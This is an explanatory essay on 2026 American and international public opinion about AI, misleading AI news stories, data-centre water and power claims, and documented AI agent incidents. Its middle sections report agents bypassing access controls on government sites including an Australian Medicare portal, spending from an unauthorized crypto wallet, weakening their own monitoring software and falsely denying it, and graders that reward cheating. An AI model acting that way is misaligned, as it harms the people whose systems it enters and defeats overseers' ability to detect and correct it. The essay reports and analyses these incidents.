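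The same researchers gave another 718 people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, some of which described the systems in human terms. The wording made little or no difference. If that holds for news stories, writing that a chatbot "thinks" does less harm than leaving out that the engineer it blackmailed was fictional.

In the Sentience Institute's surveys, more Americans expected sentient machines to be harmful in 2026 than in 2021, despite the stories in between about the drone, the blackmail test and the outages. False alarms are therefore unlikely to have made the public as a whole less concerned, though they may have had that effect on people who follow the corrections closely.

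False versions of these stories may do more damage by suggesting the wrong remedy. Facebook's engineers solved their problem by checking what the training rewarded, but the story that they panicked and pulled the plug suggests that every AI needs an off switch. If hurried repairs caused some of the November outages, organizations need more time and staff to test repairs before installing them, whereas blaming a rogue AI suggests that the government needs defences against rogue AI.

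The effect of these stories on law is harder to trace. Anthropic wanted its test to reach policymakers, and Mullin took up the theory about the outages within days, but neither fact shows that a rule followed. Some of President Trump's allies were frustrated with the government's response to the outages, according to Hindustan Times' *Cascade of Outages Triggers Conspiracy Theories—and Finger-Pointing* (2026). There is at least one sign that the theory did not crowd out practical work. On 17 November, the day after Mullin went on television and blamed AI, the cybersecurity agency within his department urged organizations to patch a serious flaw in the programming language Java, which a startup had found with the help of AI.

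## What the public asked for in 2026, and the control failures on record

Markwayne Mullin offered no evidence that AI caused the outages of November 2026, but by then there were better-documented reasons to question whether people could control AI systems. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents taking unauthorized actions, and one of its agents had got into a government health portal in Australia. In the same months, pollsters were asking Americans how they wanted the government to handle AI. Because these failures are on record, we can check whether the public's demands missed them.

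### What people endorse when pollsters ask

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026), and nearly as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held these views, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The parties differed more on pace, with 76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 64% of all adults saying AI was developing too quickly.

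Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" had 86% support and 9% opposition. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Twelve days earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most of them worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

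These majorities are large, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and "human control" can mean several things. The eight in ten could include a truck driver who wants a human at the wheel, a programmer who wants to be able to stop an agent halfway through a task, and somebody who wants Congress rather than technology companies to make the decisions.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents harming it. The incidents OpenAI published fit neither description well, since nobody directed the agents to do harm and the agents weren't attacking humanity.

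General worry about AI also came before most of the known failures. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* describes a Pew Research Center report, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults and some earlier polling, in which roughly two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly. That is about the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Most of OpenAI's published incidents happened in May or June and became public from the summer on, so they don't seem to have changed these general measures much. Such polls therefore can't show whether people noticed the failures.

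Many people also doubted that their demands would be met. In the Pew report, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

### What people choose when they have to give something up

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, choosing one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they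 would apply nationally or internationally. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. That understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and such pairs can't reveal a preference between aims. In the other 57%, the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time:

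0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% ≈ 56%

This is a clear majority, but well below 86%. The questions and respondents differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but support for safety probably shrinks when people have to give up something else they value. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to be statistically significant in China. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, which may matter because legislators tend to come from that group.

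Who made the rules and whether the rules were international each mattered only about a quarter as much as safety. Americans clearly preferred governments to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The experiment provides little evidence about AI agents that escape supervision, since none of its three subjects involved them.

### What people bring up themselves and vote on

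AP-NORC's respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important. When the Associated Press talked to some of them at length, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said he could do nothing about where AI was going. He might well have rated human control "extremely important", but he would probably vote based on trucking jobs.

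Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think this is typical. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in a story about extinction. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raised concern about AI. Some of the researchers work for organizations that campaign on AI and want to know which messages are effective, so their conclusion needs confirmation from researchers with less at stake.

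Some people raise loss of control in their own words. In June 2023, interviewers telephoned 1,506 people in Germany and asked those who saw AI as a risk to explain why. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, sort the answers into five themes: jobs, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data, and uncertainty about society. But the same questionnaire asked whether people feared that AI would become uncontrollable. If interviewers read out that statement first, it may have prompted some of the answers.

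The American midterm elections of November 2026 are better evidence of what people will act on. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Human control of AI was not the main theme. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reports that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and industry-funded groups did poorly. It says this makes strong federal legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

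Theusch's worry about jobs has a factual basis and is not a folk theory that needs correcting. In April 2026 Meta and Microsoft together cut 23,000 jobs in a single day, and both cited their investment in AI. AI may not have taken over those workers' tasks, since a company can also cut staff to pay for data centres.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI set up a public page of incidents after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on the page by 16 October, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October.

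In one case that OpenAI marked "critical", an internal model working on a research task tried to get data from a government statistics website, which Forlini could not identify. When the site blocked its request, the model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was "ethical", but continued.

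In another case, on 26 June, a model that needed to make a payment to complete a test used a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. It had found the wallet's details in public and reasoned, as a person might, that the money was "effectively abandoned" because anybody could steal it. This reasoning came before the act, so it is better evidence of why the model acted than an explanation given afterwards, though it may still be incomplete.

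These are alignment failures, and the automated graders that score a model's work during training may have helped cause them. In the hospital case, a grader marked some responses correct and others incorrect. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suggested in a September essay that automated graders had similarly rewarded cheating before the Hugging Face hack. When a grader misses cheating, the model still gets the points, and training makes cheating more likely.

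Training can favour cheating even when the grader catches most of it. Suppose an agent can't do a task honestly and scores 0 if it gives up. If it cheats, the grader catches it 60% of the time and gives 0, and otherwise gives 1 point. Cheating then earns 0.4 points on average, which is more than giving up earns. A penalty of more than two-thirds of a point for each detected cheat would make giving up the better option.

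In mid-October OpenAI added four incidents, all from June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. The late detection was a control failure on top of the alignment failure, because OpenAI could not stop behaviour it had not noticed. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring.

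On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Outside testers also found gaps in the company's monitoring of its agents.

The published cases are only part of the total. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity". *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of AI agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide what it was doing. These numbers don't show how common such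 behavior is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without it, and companies that look harder will find more.

### The Medicare breach

The incident with the largest political effect did little direct damage. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent on a test run was researching Australian public spending on medicines when it got into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and file names, and that OpenAI saw no sign that it had reached patients' personal details. Some of the files were not public, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

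The government learned of the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised it in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the breach may also have affected three other government systems.

The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced it would make companies report AI breaches and would create a regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans "significant penalties". The government had waited about three months to be told of the breach, and the reporting duty is meant to shorten such delays.

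A duty to report works only if companies must also look for incidents, because they can't report what they haven't noticed. The government may also have been responsible for some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

### Demands and failures side by side

The main US federal response is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed on deadlines for carrying it out.

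| What people want | What has gone wrong | Official response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI under human control | Agents got past access controls, and some weakened their own monitoring | White House accord: internal safety teams by 31 December |
| Independent safety standards | OpenAI learned of some incidents months later | White House accord: outside auditors by 31 December, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |
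| Prompt notice of AI breaches | Australia learned of the Medicare breach about three months later | Australia plans compulsory reporting, a regulator and penalties |
| Protection for workers | Large layoffs at companies investing in AI | Not among the accord's announced deadlines |
| Protection for children | States allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide | Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June |
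| Less strain on water and power from data centres | Heavy use in particular towns and regions | Mostly local decisions on permits, and possible national rules in Australia |

The first two rows match quite well. The poll questions didn't mention automated graders or monitoring software, but an outside auditor is a reasonable response when a company learns about its own agents' misconduct months late. The main mismatch is that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent standards, while the accord is voluntary. A false belief about AI doesn't explain that gap. Trump had argued against slowing AI development because China might pull ahead.

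It is also unclear how much the accord was a response to public opinion. AP-NORC's interviews ended the day before the signing, and Quinnipiac published its poll the day after. The accord followed a summer of reported incidents, which may have prompted it, but the timing alone doesn't prove this.

### When pressure followed a failure

Pressure followed a real failure most clearly in Australia, where an identified company was responsible for a breach of a government department on a known date. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026) describes the planned regulator as a response to the breach. The government also had other reasons to act, but it announced its plan within seven weeks of the breach becoming public.

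On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that on 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents and began introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

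There was no public pressure over the cryptocurrency wallet between June and September because OpenAI itself had not yet discovered the incident. The same is true of most of the published cases. Late detection and late disclosure explain the lack of pressure better than any folk theory does. Worry about water or jobs could not have drawn attention away from incidents the public did not yet know about.

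Public pressure was uneven after these failures were disclosed. A breach of a national health portal reached the United Nations, while a model's use of somebody's test wallet got a few paragraphs in the business press. The cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring arguably matter more for control than either, because every other safeguard depends on somebody noticing a problem. Yet they are harder to picture than a break-in, and no law or official inquiry is known to have followed. If displacement has happened anywhere, it is probably here, where one real failure has overshadowed another.

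### A bottle of water for every question

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, are the main issue competing with control failures for public attention. The evidence supports some complaints about them and contradicts others. The best-known false belief is that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. It is partly based on fact, since many data centres, and many of the power stations that supply them, are cooled by evaporating water.

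Published estimates of the water AI uses per response range from 0.26 to 519 millilitres. In 2023 a team that included Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, estimated that GPT-3 used 10 to 50 millilitres for a medium-length answer. In 2024 the Washington Post, working with Ren's university, published a figure of 519 millilitres for a 100-word email written by GPT-4. In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a figure equivalent to about 0.32 millilitres for the average ChatGPT query. Two months later Google reported 0.26 millilitres for a typical text prompt to its Gemini app.

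The highest estimate is about 2,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because Ren's 2023 estimate included the water that power stations use, whereas Google counted only cooling at its own data centres. Models and computers had also become more efficient, and the prompts differed in length. The companies have an interest in low numbers and haven't published enough for outsiders to check them fully.

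A rough calculation shows that an ordinary question can't use a whole bottle of water. In July 2025 ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 519 millilitres each, they would have used 1.3 billion litres a day. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that all data centres in the United States, for all purposes and including the water used by their power stations, consumed about 2.4 billion litres a day in 2023. One chatbot's text answers would have used more than half as much. At Altman's figure, the same prompts would have used about 800,000 litres a day, roughly what 700 American households use.

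The number of litres used per question is a poor guide to how data centres affect a particular town's water supply. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used about 1.3 billion litres, more than a quarter of the city's water. That is 3.7 million litres a day, more than four times what all of ChatGPT's prompts would use in a day at Altman's figure. Data centres also run search engines, store photographs and stream video, and a single site can serve people all over the world while drawing its water from one river or aquifer.

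The water that data centres evaporated on site in 2023 equalled only about 0.1% of what American public water systems withdrew. Residents of The Dalles can still reasonably ask what will happen in a dry summer. They also had good reason to complain about secrecy, however much water Google used, because the city went to court to keep Google's water figures from a newspaper before releasing them in 2022.

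The journalist Karen Hao acknowledged in late 2025 that her book *Empire of AI* had greatly overstated how much water a planned data centre in Chile would use compared with the surrounding town, because of a unit error. People who learn of such a mistake may dismiss every complaint about data centres' water use, including the valid ones.

Complaints about electricity bills also have some basis. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, attributed more than $9 billion of one year's reserve capacity costs to data centres, and customers ultimately pay those costs. But a 2025 analysis by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that in recent years prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew, because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. Whether a new data centre raises its neighbours' bills therefore depends on how much spare capacity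 the grid has and who pays for new lines.

A false belief about water could lead to a bad rule. A council that believes each question to an AI uses a bottle of water might ban evaporative cooling, and the data centre might then use more electricity to cool itself. In a region with little spare capacity, that would add to the bills that people were also complaining about. A council will get more useful protection by asking for the expected water use on the hottest day, the source of the water and the right to publish the figures, none of which requires a number for each question.

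It is much harder to show that concern about water use has displaced work on controlling AI. Tucson's city council voted against a large data centre in August 2025 after residents objected to its use of water and power, but the council has no authority over how OpenAI monitors its agents. Most decisions about data centres are similarly local, so the people who make them would not otherwise be supervising AI companies.

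National legislators face both issues, and in Australia the two have so far reinforced each other. The Medicare breach intensified scrutiny of data-centre approvals, and new laws from 2027 may cover both data centres and the reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). The American Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a harder test, because voters are pressing for action on electricity bills but not on monitoring software. If Congress passes a bill on data centres while one on agents waits, it should be possible to tell from the record whether the data-centre bill displaced the agent bill or the agent bill lacked support anyway.

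### Does one fear drive out another?

Researchers have tested a version of displacement on individuals, but in the opposite direction. Some critics of the AI industry argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

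Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The main sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

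People in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, takes this as support for the view that one worry about AI usually adds to another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions, on other grounds, the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say such talk creates hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have led to the investment, which then led to the talk. Even if the critics had the order right, more investment would not necessarily mean less attention to present harms.

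The distortion claim depends on the reverse effect, that worry about an imagined everyday harm, such as each question using a bottle of water, reduces concern about losing control of AI. Hoes and Gilardi also had one group read only about immediate harms, and their data are public, so someone could check whether that group became less concerned about catastrophe than the control group. That would be a closer test, but the harms in those headlines were real, not imagined.

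Ratings are also a weak test of displacement in either direction, because a person can give ten out of ten to everything, whereas legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited inspectors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention. On those questions, the evidence from Australia, where one failure added to the pressure over data centres, is more relevant than ratings, although it comes from only one country.

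### Would people who knew more ask for something different?

In the seven-country survey, people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. The Future of Life Institute's American survey found a similar pattern, but Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis of the seven-country data also controlled for education, politics, age, income and several attitudes, and the link remained.

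The survey's three questions, with the answers face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, tested knowledge of the news more than understanding of how AI works. Someone could get all three right and still be among the 45% of Americans who told the Searchlight Institute that a chatbot looks up its answers. The survey also can't show that learning about AI changes people's minds, since people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

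The findings on trust in government are less consistent. In the American survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, people who trusted the government more tended to want tighter control of AI, but trust made no detectable difference across the seven countries. The later, seven-country survey asked only whether AI needed regulation, not whether to slow it down or ban it, which may explain why the results differ.

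No published experiment is known to have corrected a false belief about AI and then measured what people wanted the government to do. In one of the closest experiments, Hoes and Gilardi changed which risks people read about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes another, which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article, and so tested persuasion rather than correction.

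Researchers could easily test the distortion claim with an experiment. They could find people who believe the bottle-of-water claim, show half of them an accurate account of data-centre water use and the other half something unrelated, and then ask everyone to divide 100 government inspectors among water, jobs, children's safety and AI agents that exceed their instructions. Dividing a fixed number would reveal trade-offs that ratings hide. If the distortion claim is right, the corrected group should assign fewer inspectors to water and more to agents than the other group does. They might instead assign more to jobs, or just as many to water because they cared about their town's river all along. With about 1,600 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who assign any inspectors to agents.
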